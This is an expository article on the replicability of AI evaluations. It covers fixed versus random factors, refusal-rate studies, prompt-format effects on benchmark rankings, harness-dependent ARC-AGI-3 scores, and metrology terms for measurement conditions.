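# Replicability of applied AI evaluations: what the protocol fixes and what the hypothesis lets vary

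## Repeating an evaluation: the terms and a running example

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system does under stated conditions. Testers give a model a set of tasks or requests, score its answers by some rule and report a number, such as the share of exam questions it got right or the share of dangerous requests it refused. Developers, regulators and researchers then use that number in situations that differ from the test in many small ways. How far they can trust it depends in part on whether another team would get about the same result if it ran the evaluation again. But no second evaluation matches the first in every respect, so somebody has to decide which differences matter.

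In an invented example, a team of researchers sends 400 harmful requests to a language model, each once and with an identically worded instruction. An automated judge (another model that marks each answer as a refusal or not) counts 344 refusals, and the team reports that the model refuses 86% of harmful requests. Later, a second team reads the report, collects new harmful requests, writes its own wording of the instruction, and tests what it believes is the same model with the same judge. It finds a refusal rate of 78%.

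Luck in the choice of requests could explain some of the eight-point gap between the two rates. If the teams had differed only in which 400 requests they drew at random from one large pool, the standard error of the first rate would be $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14 / 400}$, or about 1.7 percentage points, and that of the difference between the rates would be about 2.7 points. The gap is roughly three times the standard error of the difference, so this kind of luck is a poor explanation by itself. But the wording differed too. The gap counts as a failure to replicate only if the new wording is a fair test, and that depends on what the first team meant.

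If the first team meant that the model refuses 86% of such requests under that exact instruction, then the second team measured something else, and both numbers can be right. If the first team meant that the model refuses about 86% however the instruction is worded, then a new wording is a fair test and 78% counts against the claim, although with one wording in each study nobody can tell how much the rate usually varies between wordings. The first team might even have meant only those 400 requests, as people often do with a standard benchmark, and then the new requests also put the second study outside the claim. The sentence "the model refuses 86% of harmful requests" fits all of these readings, and a reader who has only the report cannot tell which one the team meant.

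### Reproducibility and replicability

Scientific disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different senses, so a committee set out its own definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The textbook chapter *What is a replication* quotes both definitions. Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same input data with the same code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies of the same scientific question that each collect their own data.

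In the example, an outsider who runs the same judging and counting procedure on the first team's saved answers and gets 344 out of 400 has reproduced the result. This check is useful because it catches missing files and arithmetic errors, but it could not have produced the 78%. The second team collected new data, so its study bears on replicability, provided that it asked the same question. With language models, the difference between reproducibility and replicability depends on whether the team calls the model again. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a team that resends the same 400 requests will get somewhat different answers, which count as new data.

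Not everyone uses the words this way. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) reports Barba's classification of three usages in the literature. Some authors make no distinction, some follow the pattern above, and others swap the two words, so that "replicability" means working with the original study's materials and "reproducibility" means that independent researchers reach the same result with their own methods and data. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete, 2021) records that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society whose terms many computer scientists follow, swapped its two definitions on 24 August 2020. Readers of computing papers from around that time may need to check which definition is meant.

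The Association's present definitions also differ slightly from the National Academies', which depend on whether the data are new. The Association calls a result reproducible when a different team gets it with the same experimental setup, and replicable when a different team gets it with a different setup. The second team in the example kept the model and the judge but wrote its own requests and instruction, so its setup was partly the same and partly different.

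Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, reviewed the competing definitions (34 by Desai and colleagues' count) and found that, with few exceptions, they all concern repeating an experiment by the same or a similar procedure while the conditions vary to different degrees. The disagreement over terms is therefore largely about how much may change. We can ask this directly about each condition, and statisticians already have terms for doing so.

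### Factors, levels, and the two roles a factor can play

A factor is any setting of an evaluation that could be different, and a level is one value of that setting. In the example, the instruction wording is a factor. Each way to phrase the instruction is a level, and the first team used one of them. The requests, the model version, the judge and the number of runs are also factors.

López-Ibáñez and colleagues, who write about optimisation algorithms that imitate natural selection, distinguish random factors from fixed ones. A random factor has many possible values. The claim covers some range or distribution of them, and the experiment tests a random sample. A fixed factor may have as many possible values, but the experimenter chooses which to test, and the evidence supports the claim only for those.

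*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) distinguishes two sorts of fixed factor, in a list adapted from a standard textbook on experimental design. The experimenter keeps a held-constant factor, such as the operating system, at a single level, presuming that it hardly affects the result. A design factor, such as the number of worked examples in the prompt, has a few levels that the experimenter expects to matter. In AI evaluations, the presumption about held-constant factors deserves some suspicion. The first team held its judge constant, but a stricter judge might have marked many of the same answers differently. A study that keeps a factor at one level supports claims about that level only, whether or not the factor affects the result.

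Matteucci and Neumann also list noise factors, such as the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), which experimenters include only to average them out. López-Ibáñez and colleagues treat the seed as a typical random factor. It is simpler to follow them, since the seeds used in a study stand for a wider population of runs. The seed can also have a large effect. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pham and colleagues trained one small image-recognition network 16 times with identical settings and different seeds, and got accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. Each of those training runs produced a different network. Results from repeated runs of one finished model should vary far less, but a study with one run per request provides no way to check.

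Matteucci and Neumann write $\Omega_i$ for the set of levels of factor $i$ and give it a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}_i$, which describes how likely each level is. An experimental condition takes one level from every factor, so the set of all conditions is the product $\Omega = \prod_i \Omega_i$. This product splits into a fixed part and a random part, $\Omega = \Omega_f \times \Omega_r$. To run a study, the experimenter chooses one configuration $\omega_f$ in $\Omega_f$, draws levels of the random factors independently from their distributions, and records the result $X(\omega)$ for each condition. To repeat the study, the experimenter keeps $\omega_f$ and draws new levels of the random factors.

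In the refusal example, let $X(w, r)$ equal 1 if the judge marks a refusal when the model receives request $r$ under wording $w$, and 0 otherwise, and leave aside the randomness in the model's own answers. If the wording is fixed at the first team's version $w_1$, the study is after

$$\mathbb{E}_r[X(w_1, r)],$$

the average over requests under that one wording. If the wording is random, it is after

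$$\mathbb{E}_w \mathbb{E}_r[X(w, r)],$$

the average over wordings and requests together. The first team's 86% estimates the first quantity from 400 draws. As an estimate of the second quantity it rests on 400 requests but a single wording, and another thousand requests would do nothing about that.

The notation also makes it clear that a random factor needs a distribution, which is easy to overlook in prose. "Harmful requests" could mean those that ordinary users send or those that professional testers devise to break the model, and the average refusal rate may well differ between the two. Matteucci and Neumann add that the experimenter may want to restrict a factor with no natural bounds to a bounded set, and then the claim covers only that set.

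### The parts of a study

A list of factors can be long, so a scheme for finding them helps. Writers on replication most often borrow the psychologist Lee Cronbach's scheme, which divides a study into units, treatments, observations and settings. Many authors now call the third part "outcomes". Shadish, Cook and Campbell often do so in *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* because what researchers observe about outcomes is central to any question of cause and effect.

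| Part | What it covers | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | The elements that researchers sample from a population | 400 harmful requests | New harmful requests |
| Treatments | The independent variables | The model under test | The same model, as far as the team knows |
| Outcomes | What researchers measure, and how | Refusal or not, according to the automated judge | The same |
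| Setting | Everything else that can affect the outcome | One instruction wording, one run per request | A new wording |

Some entries could arguably go under a different heading. A team studying which instruction makes a model refuse most often would vary the wording and list it under treatments. Neither team here compares wordings, so the wording is listed under setting. The judge goes under outcomes because, in practice, a response counts as a refusal when the judge marks it as one.

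Judging which details of the setting matter depends mostly on common sense. *What is a replication* uses room temperature as an example. A few degrees make no difference in many experiments, but in a chemistry experiment with a sensitive reaction they can make it a different experiment. The wording of instructions could be like either case, and the first team couldn't know which because it had tried only one wording.

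Cronbach made a further distinction, which Shadish, Cook and Campbell present in simplified form, warning that his own definitions were not always consistent. In lower case, *utos* stands for the units, treatments, observations and settings that a study sampled. In capitals, *UTOS* stands for the domain that the researchers were asking about. *\*UTOS* stands for units, treatments, observations and settings that nobody in the study observed directly. The first team described its *utos* well enough (400 requests, one wording, one run each, one judge) but never stated its *UTOS*. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the team's question covers a differently worded instruction.

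### Why no factor is fixed or random by nature

One way to fill the gap is to follow custom. Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026), in *The Quantification of Replicability*, observe that researchers typically treat the units as random and the treatment, the observations and the setting as fixed. By that custom, the instruction wording is fixed and the second team should not have changed it. But we can't infer from the custom what the first team meant. The philosopher Branden Fitelson notes in his lecture slides *What is a Replication?* (2026) that Cronbach's scheme supplies a vocabulary but no rule about which of the four parts a replication may vary. For a rule, he turns to Machery's *What Is a Replication?* (2020), which defines a replication as an experiment that draws a new sample of the components the original experimenters treated as random. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*,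 dispute part of this account.

The word "treated" matters in Machery's definition because the experimenter gives a factor its role by deciding what to claim. Matteucci and Neumann illustrate this with datasets. The same dataset can have different roles in different studies. Researchers who compare many classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on a large scale want their ranking to hold for data they have not tried, so they treat the dataset as a random factor. Researchers who study prediction on one dataset hold it constant and randomly vary how they split it into training and testing parts.

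In another of their examples, three language models must each find the one move that gives checkmate in a chess puzzle. The question is whether a model keeps its rank from one board position to another, so the position is random, drawn from a finite pool, and the number of worked examples in the prompt is fixed. To test whether the ranking holds when the number of worked examples changes, an evaluator would have to make that number random too, or report results separately for several values.

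The same holds for every row of the table above. In a refusal study, the model is a fixed factor if the claim is about one product. If the claim is that a certain trick gets past the safety training of language models in general, the model is a random factor, and a study of one model has a sample size of one. The judge is fixed if "refusal" means a refusal by that judge's standard, but random if the claim is supposed to hold for any competent judge.

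However, López-Ibáñez and colleagues point out that some factors have to stay fixed because nobody knows an unbiased way to sample them. Their example is the space of all "interesting" mathematical functions for testing an optimiser. Researchers who choose their own test functions may speculate that the result holds more widely, but their experiment directly supports only a claim about the functions they chose. Instruction wordings are much the same. No register of all reasonable wordings exists, so a team that writes one by hand has chosen it rather than sampled it, whatever the team later claims. If somebody built a pool of wordings and sampled from it, the claim would extend to that pool but no further.

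Rules for working out each factor's role from the claim are a separate matter, but they apply only once somebody has stated the claim. If the first team says what the 86% was about only after the 78% comes in, it can choose whichever interpretation lets its result stand.

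## Deciding from the claim what is fixed and what may vary

To sort its factors, a team can write out the claim in full, list the factors, check whether the claim names a level for each one, and assign each a role. It should finish before seeing any results.

### Writing the claim and listing the factors

In *Design Principles for Falsifiable, Replicable and Reproducible Empirical ML Research*, Vranješ and Niggemann (2024) describe a hypothesis as a relationship among the independent variables $X$, which the experimenter manipulates, the dependent variables $Y$, which the experimenter observes, and the control variables $C$. They write the null hypothesis as $\phi(X, C, Y) = 0$, where $\phi$ expresses the supposed effect. If a team compares the refusal rates of two models, $X$ is the model, $Y$ is the refusal rate and $\phi$ is the difference between the two rates. $C$ includes everything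 the team keeps the same for both models.

This form makes a team write down its controls, but it has no place for the population from which a random factor's levels are sampled. Vranješ and Niggemann do advise researchers who want a result that holds beyond one application to treat the data or the use case as a variable. The claim must then also state which data or use cases it covers.

"The model refuses 86% of harmful requests" leaves out nearly all of these details. Suppose the first team had instead written down, before testing, the quantity it wanted to estimate (its estimand): the share of harmful requests from a stated pool that version 3 of the model refuses, averaged over the ways a developer might word the instruction, when the model has no tools and a named judge marks the answers. Readers could then tell from the estimand most of what must stay fixed and what may vary.

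The list of factors should include those the claim doesn't mention. The team can start with Cronbach's four headings, then go through its own code and note every value somebody chose. It is easy to lose track of small settings. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, tested GPT-4 on simple tasks such as counting the items in a list. They give the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, as 0.7 in one sentence and as 0.9 two sentences later. They released their data, but someone who had only the paper would have to guess which temperature they used.

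### Does the claim name the level?

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, offer a rule for deciding whether to report the levels of a factor separately or average over them. If a reported result names the level, as "two-shot accuracy" (accuracy when the prompt contains two solved examples) does, then each level is a separate question and gets its own result. If the result does not name the level, and the levels are exchangeable, meaning that any one of them could stand in for another, the researcher averages over them. When unsure, the researcher reports each level separately. Li and Ni call a separately reported setting a "protocol" and an averaged one a "replicate", which correspond to a level of a design factor and a level of a random factor.

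The rule works on short names like "two-shot accuracy" because researchers habitually name certain settings and leave out others. Li and Ni scored a model by taking the option letter to which it gave the highest probability, and nobody puts that into the name of a result. It doesn't follow that the scoring method is a random factor. Their own guarantees require the same scoring for every model, so in effect they hold it constant, but the rule has no separate outcome for a factor of this kind. The finer classes that Matteucci and Neumann adapt from Montgomery's textbook on experimental design do have one. With those classes added, and with the full claim in place of the short name, a team can ask four questions about each factor:

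1. Does the claim name one level? Then the factor is held constant at that level.
2. Does the claim name several levels? Then it is a design factor, with a result for each level.
3. Does the claim name no level, and are the levels exchangeable? Then it is a random factor, and the team draws levels from a stated population.
4. Are the levels not exchangeable, or is the team unsure? Then it is a design factor for the time being.

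Some factors count as random by the third question, but nobody knows how to sample them without bias. López-Ibáñez and colleagues raise this difficulty about test functions. In such cases, the team has to narrow its claim to the levels it can test. If a setting such as the temperature had one value throughout but is not in the claim, the team has to either add that value to the claim or start varying it.

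Montgomery classifies factors partly by how much the experimenter expects them to matter, but Li and Ni's results give a reason not to rely on such expectations. They ran each of their models under 32 prompt settings and measured how much of the variation in accuracy each factor explained. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the number of solved examples accounted for 73% of the variance. For Qwen2-0.5B, its same-sized predecessor, the number of examples accounted for only 4%, and the instruction wording for 71%. Someone who had studied only one of these models would have formed the wrong expectation about the other. The wording of the claim is a safer guide because it doesn't change with the model.

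### What a second study may change

Once the factors have roles, it is easier to say what kind of study a second team has run. López-Ibáñez and colleagues distinguish four kinds, based on the factors and the artifacts (the code, the data files and sometimes the whole computing environment).

| Their label | Artifacts | Random factors | Fixed factors | Replication or extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
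| Repeatability | Original | Original levels | Original levels | Neither: an exact rerun |
| Reproducibility | Original | New levels | Original levels | Replication |
| Replicability | New | New levels | Original levels | Replication |
| Generalisability | Original or new | New levels | New levels | Extension |

Their "reproducibility" already involves drawing new levels of the random factors, so it is broader than the National Academies' term, which requires the same data. The artifacts column is useful because a team that reuses the original code also reuses its mistakes. But if the claim depends on particular hardware or a particular programming language, that artifact becomes a fixed factor, and a study that changes it is closer to an extension. A fixed factor can also be a procedure for choosing a value rather than the value itself, which matters when a team freezes its protocol.

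When a result fails to generalise, López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend that the second team return to the original levels of the fixed factors. If the result still fails, the team should return to the original artifacts and, if possible, the original random seeds. In the refusal example, the second team changed the requests and the wording at the same time. If the claim had fixed the wording, that team would have run an extension without first replicating the result, and it could not have told which change produced the 78%.

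Parmigiani (2023), in *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules*, approaches replicability from medicine, where hospitals use programs to predict, for example, which patients have sepsis. Like the National Academies, he asks for consistent results across studies, but he also accepts data collected for other purposes. The prediction rule stays fixed while the study varies. In one project, he and his colleagues ran 14 published rules for predicting ovarian cancer survival, without changing them, on every suitable dataset they could find.

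The random factor here is a whole study, and studies differ in many ways at once, such as in their patients, laboratory equipment and record-keeping. Parmigiani therefore wants assessors to identify the sources of variation across which the rule should hold, and to set the criteria for including studies before they analyse anything. A refusal study designed this way would use test sets from several organisations instead of more requests from one pool. This would be a harder test, but if results differed between two organisations' test sets, it would be difficult to tell which difference between the sets was responsible.

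"Consistent" also needs a definition. Parmigiani computes the average utility $\mathcal{U}_k$ that a user of the rule gets in study $k$, and calls the rule $\epsilon$-replicable if no two studies differ by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{k,k'} |\mathcal{U}_k - \mathcal{U}_{k'}| \le \epsilon.$$

The verdict can then differ between users. Suppose that in one study a model wrongly answers harmful requests in 4% of all cases and wrongly refuses harmless ones in 12%, while in another both figures are 8%. A user who minds both errors equally gets a total of 16% in each study, so the two agree perfectly. A user who minds a harmful answer ten times as much as a wrong refusal gets weighted totals of 52 and 88.

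Matteucci and Neumann make a related point with a large collection of language-model results. They fix the task and the number of solved examples, let the subtask vary, and ask four questions of the same data: whether GPT-3 keeps its rank, whether the best models stay the same, whether the whole ranking stays the same, and whether the raw scores stay the same. One of these outcomes can be stable while another is not, so researchers have to specify the outcome in their claim as precisely as the factors.

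### A reversal on ARC-Easy

Li and Ni tested 15 small open models on the 2,365 four-option questions of ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. Every model answered every question under 16 prompt configurations, each pairing one of four instruction wordings with one of four orders of the answer options. Li and Ni ran the full set twice, once with no solved examples and once with the same two solved examples before every question. By the naming rule, wording and option order are factors to average over, and the number of examples is a design factor.

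Qwen2-1.5B trails Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points with no examples but leads by 16.6 with two. Chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain either gap. Li and Ni compared 105 pairs of models in both settings, using intervals wide enough that all of them should contain the true difference at once about 95% of the time. The intervals for both gaps exclude zero.

Had they treated the number of examples as a random factor, they would have averaged the two gaps and reported that Qwen2-1.5B leads by 6.4 points. The average is correct arithmetic, but it gives no hint that the order of the two models depends on the prompt. It also depends on the equal weights. If a share $w$ of all use is zero-shot, the average gap is

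$$-3.8\,w + 16.6\,(1 - w) = 16.6 - 20.4\,w,$$

which falls to zero when $w$ is about 0.81. For people who nearly always prompt without examples, the pooled comparison names the wrong model. A random factor needs a distribution, and nobody had proposed one for the number of examples. The equal weights came from having run both settings the same number of times.

Across ARC-Easy and three other multiple-choice benchmarks, Li and Ni found 16 reversals among 270 pairs, and pooling the results produced a single winner for 15 of them. Fifteen of the reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B, so the 16 are not independent evidence. In the other, on ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-0.5B leads Qwen2-0.5B by 6.1 points with no examples and trails by 6.9 with two. The study therefore shows that averaging can hide reversals, but not how common they are in general.

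### The factor that nobody had listed

Llama-3.2-3B lost its lead because its accuracy fell from 88.5% with no examples to 67.7% with two, while Qwen2-1.5B stayed between 84% and 85%. Solved examples usually help a model, so a drop that large is odd. Li and Ni had put the two examples in the same message as the question. In a follow-up, they gave four of the models the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation, with the user asking each example question and the assistant replying with the right letter. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B with the answer options in their original order.

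| Instruction wording | No examples | Two examples in the same message | Two examples as earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3% | 78.2% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 75.2% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 77.5% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 36.6% | 89.5% |

The prompts in both right-hand columns contained two examples, so the number of examples can't have caused the drop. The drop came from how the examples were laid out, and its size depended on the wording. Li and Ni conclude that it is a property of the harness, meaning the prompts and surrounding program through which the model receives its task. They don't establish why the layout has this effect. Developers train chat models on conversations divided into turns, so a message containing solved questions may be unfamiliar to the model, though that wouldn't explain why wording 4 does so much worse than the rest.

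The follow-up included one of the reversed pairs. When the published accuracies are averaged over the four wordings, Llama-3.2-3B leads Falcon3-3B by 1.8 points with no examples, trails by 20.9 with the examples in the same message, and leads by 1.4 with the examples as turns. For this pair, at least, the reversal disappeared when the examples were given as turns. Qwen2-1.5B was not among the four models, so the 16.6-point gap has not been checked this way. If Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy stayed near 84%, it would be behind again.

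Li and Ni were right to make the number of examples a design factor. But when they moved from zero to two examples, they also changed the format of the message, and their "two-shot" label included both changes. A naming rule can sort only the factors on the list. An unlisted factor still has a level, usually the one the first programmer found convenient, and the team holds it constant without knowing.

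Parmigiani describes a trial of seven programs that read retinal images at veterans' hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta. The programs' value differed noticeably between the two hospitals, partly because the patients differed and partly because one hospital dilated pupils less often before taking the images. The list of factors included the hospital, but pupil dilation was identified only afterwards.

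No procedure will find every such factor, but a team can ask what else changes when the level of each design factor changes. It can also publish the exact prompts so that others can spot factors it missed. A surprising result, such as solved examples making a model perform worse, is a good reason to check the list of factors again.

These numbers may not carry over to other models. The largest model Li and Ni tested had about 7 billion parameters, and prompt effects mostly shrank as models got larger. Across the 32 settings, accuracy varied by 26 points for the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and by 1.1 points for the one with 7 billion parameters. Part of that shrinkage may come from the test, since a model that gets 96% of the questions right has little room to vary.

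### Two ways to get a role wrong

If a team's claim covers all reasonable wordings but it tests only one and computes a margin of error from the number of requests alone, it treats a random factor as fixed and overstates how general its result is. The psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. Two experimenters test whether people do some task, such as spelling, better with nouns or with verbs, when in truth there is no difference. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and gives all their participants the same words. One finds that people do better with nouns, the other with verbs, and both results are statistically significant. Each may well be right about the words on their own list. With more participants, they would be surer about those words but would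 learn nothing more about nouns and verbs in general.

Ball and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4. They asked it how many times "mango" appeared in random lists of mangoes and peaches, with 500 lists per condition. For lists of 20 items, the model was right 48.2% of the time, with a 95% margin of about 4.4 points by the usual formula. When they placed the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76.2%. When they kept the original wording but replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it fell to 29.6%. Both changes far exceed the margin, which accounts only for random variation in the lists. If other factors vary too, the usual margin is a lower bound on the real one.

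GPT-4 is an old model, and these percentages don't show how well current models count, but the reasoning about margins doesn't depend on the model. The first team's 86% has a margin of about 3.4 points from the choice of requests, and that margin is also only a lower bound if the claim covers other wordings.

The opposite mistake, treating a fixed factor as random, produces an average over different questions, like the 6.4-point lead on ARC-Easy. Ordinary checks may not catch this mistake because the statistical test still works correctly as a test of the average. Li and Ni simulated benchmarks on which all models were equally good, and the pooled comparison produced a false claim on 4.3% of them, about what a 5% error level allows. On simulated benchmarks where the ranking reversed between settings, the same comparison gave one overall winner for 64.6% of the reversed pairs.

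### The price of reporting separately

Li and Ni advise separate reporting in doubtful cases. They argue that separating two settings that agree only reduces power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Power falls because they name a winner only if the same model is clearly ahead in every setting. In their simulations with a stable ranking, this strict method reached the right verdict for 89.5% of pairs, while the pooled comparison found a winner for practically all of them. When the true differences were close to zero, the figures were 4.5% and 33.3%. So the loss is modest for large differences, but the strict method loses most of its power for small ones.

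The chance of detecting a real difference in every setting also falls as the number of settings grows. If each setting independently had a 90% chance of showing the difference, all of them would show it 81% of the time with two settings, 66% with four, and 43% with eight. Settings that share test questions aren't independent, so the chance should fall less than this, but it still falls.

Separate reporting reduces statistical power and also narrows the claim. If a team is unsure about wording and reports four wordings separately, it still has no result for the wording that the next developer will write. If Li and Ni had treated every prompt factor this way, they would have had 32 results for each model and no general statement about any model.

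Averaging over several prompts doesn't automatically support a claim about prompts in general. Wording is a random factor in Li and Ni's claim, but they average over four wordings that they wrote themselves, and they state their error guarantee only for that fixed set. To extend it to other prompts, they would have had to sample prompts from a stated population or assume a limit on how much a prompt can affect the result.

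They did check how well the results carry over to other wordings. After settling all verdicts, they wrote four new wordings, and 92 of the 93 model pairs with a clear winner on ARC-Easy kept that winner. They also settled the verdicts on two of the four original wordings and tested them on the other two, for all six possible splits. Only 34 of 1,324 winners changed across the four benchmarks. But the ranges they had computed for the models' ranks held for all models at once in at most two of the six splits on any benchmark. The wordings were thus a decent basis for claims about which of two models is better, but a bad one for claims about the complete ranking.

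Reporting results separately for each level therefore suits factors with a few levels that people choose on purpose, such as the number of solved examples or whether the model has tools. It suits instruction wordings, individual requests and random seeds much less well, because hardly anyone will use exactly the levels that a study tested. For those factors, it is better to draw more levels from a pool, even an imperfect one, average the results, and state what the pool was.

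A team can also publish both a result for each level and one average at stated weights, provided that it decides to do so in advance. Readers whose use differs can then compute their own average from the per-level results. Li and Ni note that adding the average makes every interval somewhat wider. They warn against first testing whether the settings disagree and pooling only if no disagreement appears, because the choice of analysis would then depend on the data and the error guarantee would be lost.

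### The refusal study, factor by factor

The table sorts the factors of the running example according to the full claim the first team might have written. The claim does not mention the settings in the last two rows, and the team would find them only by going through its code.

| Factor | Level in the claim | Role | What a replication does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3 | Held constant | Uses version 3 |
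| Tools | None | Held constant | Gives the model no tools |
| Judge | One named judge | Held constant | Uses the same judge |
| Scoring rule | Refusal or not | Held constant | Counts the same two outcomes |
| Requests | Any from the stated pool | Random | Draws new requests from that pool |
| Instruction wording | Any that a developer might write | Random | Draws new wordings |
| Randomness in the model's answers | None | Random | Runs the model again |
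| Number of runs per request | None | Held constant at one | Uses one run, or more for precision |
| Temperature | None | Held constant, once the team adds it to the claim | Uses the same temperature |
| Place of the instruction (before the conversation or inside the user's message) | None | Design factor, because the team is unsure | Reports each place separately |

The judge would move to another row if the team wanted a claim about refusals as any competent judge would see them. The judge would then be random, and the study would need several judges. The number of runs can vary here only because the claim is about an average, which more runs make more precise without changing the question. If the claim were that the model refuses a request every time in ten attempts, the number of runs would be part of what "refuses" means, and a replication would have to keep it at ten.

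Under this claim, the second team was right to change the wording, and its 78% counts as evidence. It also collected its own requests, which is more doubtful, because a replication draws requests from the stated pool. If they came from somewhere else, the team unintentionally changed the rule for drawing requests, which should have stayed fixed. The first team's claim averages over wordings, but it tested only one. Until it tests more wordings, it can report the 86% only for that one.

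## Declaring the evaluation object of a safety study

The refusal table holds the model constant at version 3. Requesting the same version from the provider may not be enough for a second team to match this row, because testers use a model through other software. Scores under one model name can differ much more than the 86% and 78% reported in the two refusal studies.

### One model name, two scores

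In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which it decides what to write into the notes it carries forward. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation while keeping what matters for the task.

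The two headline scores were also obtained at different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran every effort level under both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
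| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. Effort seems to matter a great deal under the Standard harness, where scores span 45 points, and hardly at all under the other, where they span 3 (though scores this close to 100% have little room to vary). ARC Prize publishes one score per cell without a margin of error, so the dip at low effort may be partly chance, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large and consistent to be explained that way. A score reported for "GPT-6 Astra at low effort" without the harness could be either 17.5% or 98.0%.

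OpenAI had met the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI reports the score only with both settings changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The company has an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra are consistent with this result.

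According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that it printed this too. The comparison misled readers because the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, under which Astra scored 62.7%. The like-for-like improvement is therefore 55 points, not 92.

Anthropic's model names cause a different problem. Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general release, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can get, have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that they differ in their safeguards, which block more requests from Fable users in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. But in its chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic tested the model without those extra safeguards. Where that chapter distinguishes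 the names, "Mythos 5.1" means the model on the API (the interface for programmers) with no system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), and "Fable 5.1" means the model on the claude.ai website with one. Anthropic explains this at the start of the chapter, but someone who copies a number from a table could easily miss it.

Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single harmful messages in seven languages and counted how often the response did not facilitate the harm. The rate was 94.67% on the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, so the share of failures fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on the API (where Opus 5 scored 96.34%) but better on claude.ai (where Opus 5 scored 98.54%). On this test, the claim that Fable 5.1 handles harmful requests more safely than Opus 5 therefore holds for claude.ai but not for the bare model.

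### Object, instrument and conditions

Metrology, the study of measurement, has a vocabulary for this kind of confusion, but AI testers have been slow to adopt it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that metrology is new to AI risk assessment and that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. The work began somewhat earlier in language technology, where Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, applied the definitions from the International Vocabulary of Metrology to programs that process text.

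Belz starts with an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Museum staff have recorded its weight seven times, with results from 87.2 to 92 grams. The two heaviest readings appear to predate a 1991 treatment in which conservators cleaned off dirt and corrosion, so the ring itself had changed. In 2021 one person weighed it twice on pocket scales (87.47 and 87.37 grams) and twice on bench scales (88.1 grams both times). The difference of about 0.7 grams between the scales comes from the instrument, while the 0.1-gram difference between the two pocket-scale readings arose without any deliberate change.

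In Belz's notation, each measurement is a function

$$M_i : (m, O, t_i, C_i) \mapsto v_i,$$

where $m$ is the measurand (the quantity somebody intends to measure, which in a study of this kind is the estimand), $O$ is the object, $t_i$ is the time, $C_i$ is the set of conditions and $v_i$ is the resulting value. Belz divides the conditions into those of the object, such as whether the ring had been cleaned, those of the measurement method, such as the scales, and those of the procedure, such as whether staff checked the scales against a standard weight. Repeatability is the agreement between values when all the conditions are the same. Reproducibility is the agreement when at least one condition differs, which gives that overworked word yet another meaning.

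Belz measures agreement with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. The coefficient is 2.61 for all seven weighings, 0.52 for the four from 2021, which differ only in the scales, and 0.11 and 0 for the pairs on the same scales. A curator who saw the 2.61 without the record of the cleaning might have blamed the scales.

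Belz then applies the same analysis to a program that grades language learners' essays. Five teams produced eight accuracy scores for it, from 0.680 to 0.732, with a coefficient of variation of 3.8. One researcher, Bestgen, ran the original code with the original random seed in two computing environments and got 0.680 in one and 0.722 in the other. *Quantified reproducibility assessment of NLP results* (Belz, Popović and Mille, 2022) then applied the method to 18 combinations of system and measure. *QRA++* (2025), a later version of the method, keeps the principle that repeatability and reproducibility are properties of measurements and not of systems or scores. On that view, asking whether Astra's 62.7% is reproducible requires specifying the harness, the effort level and the other measurement conditions.

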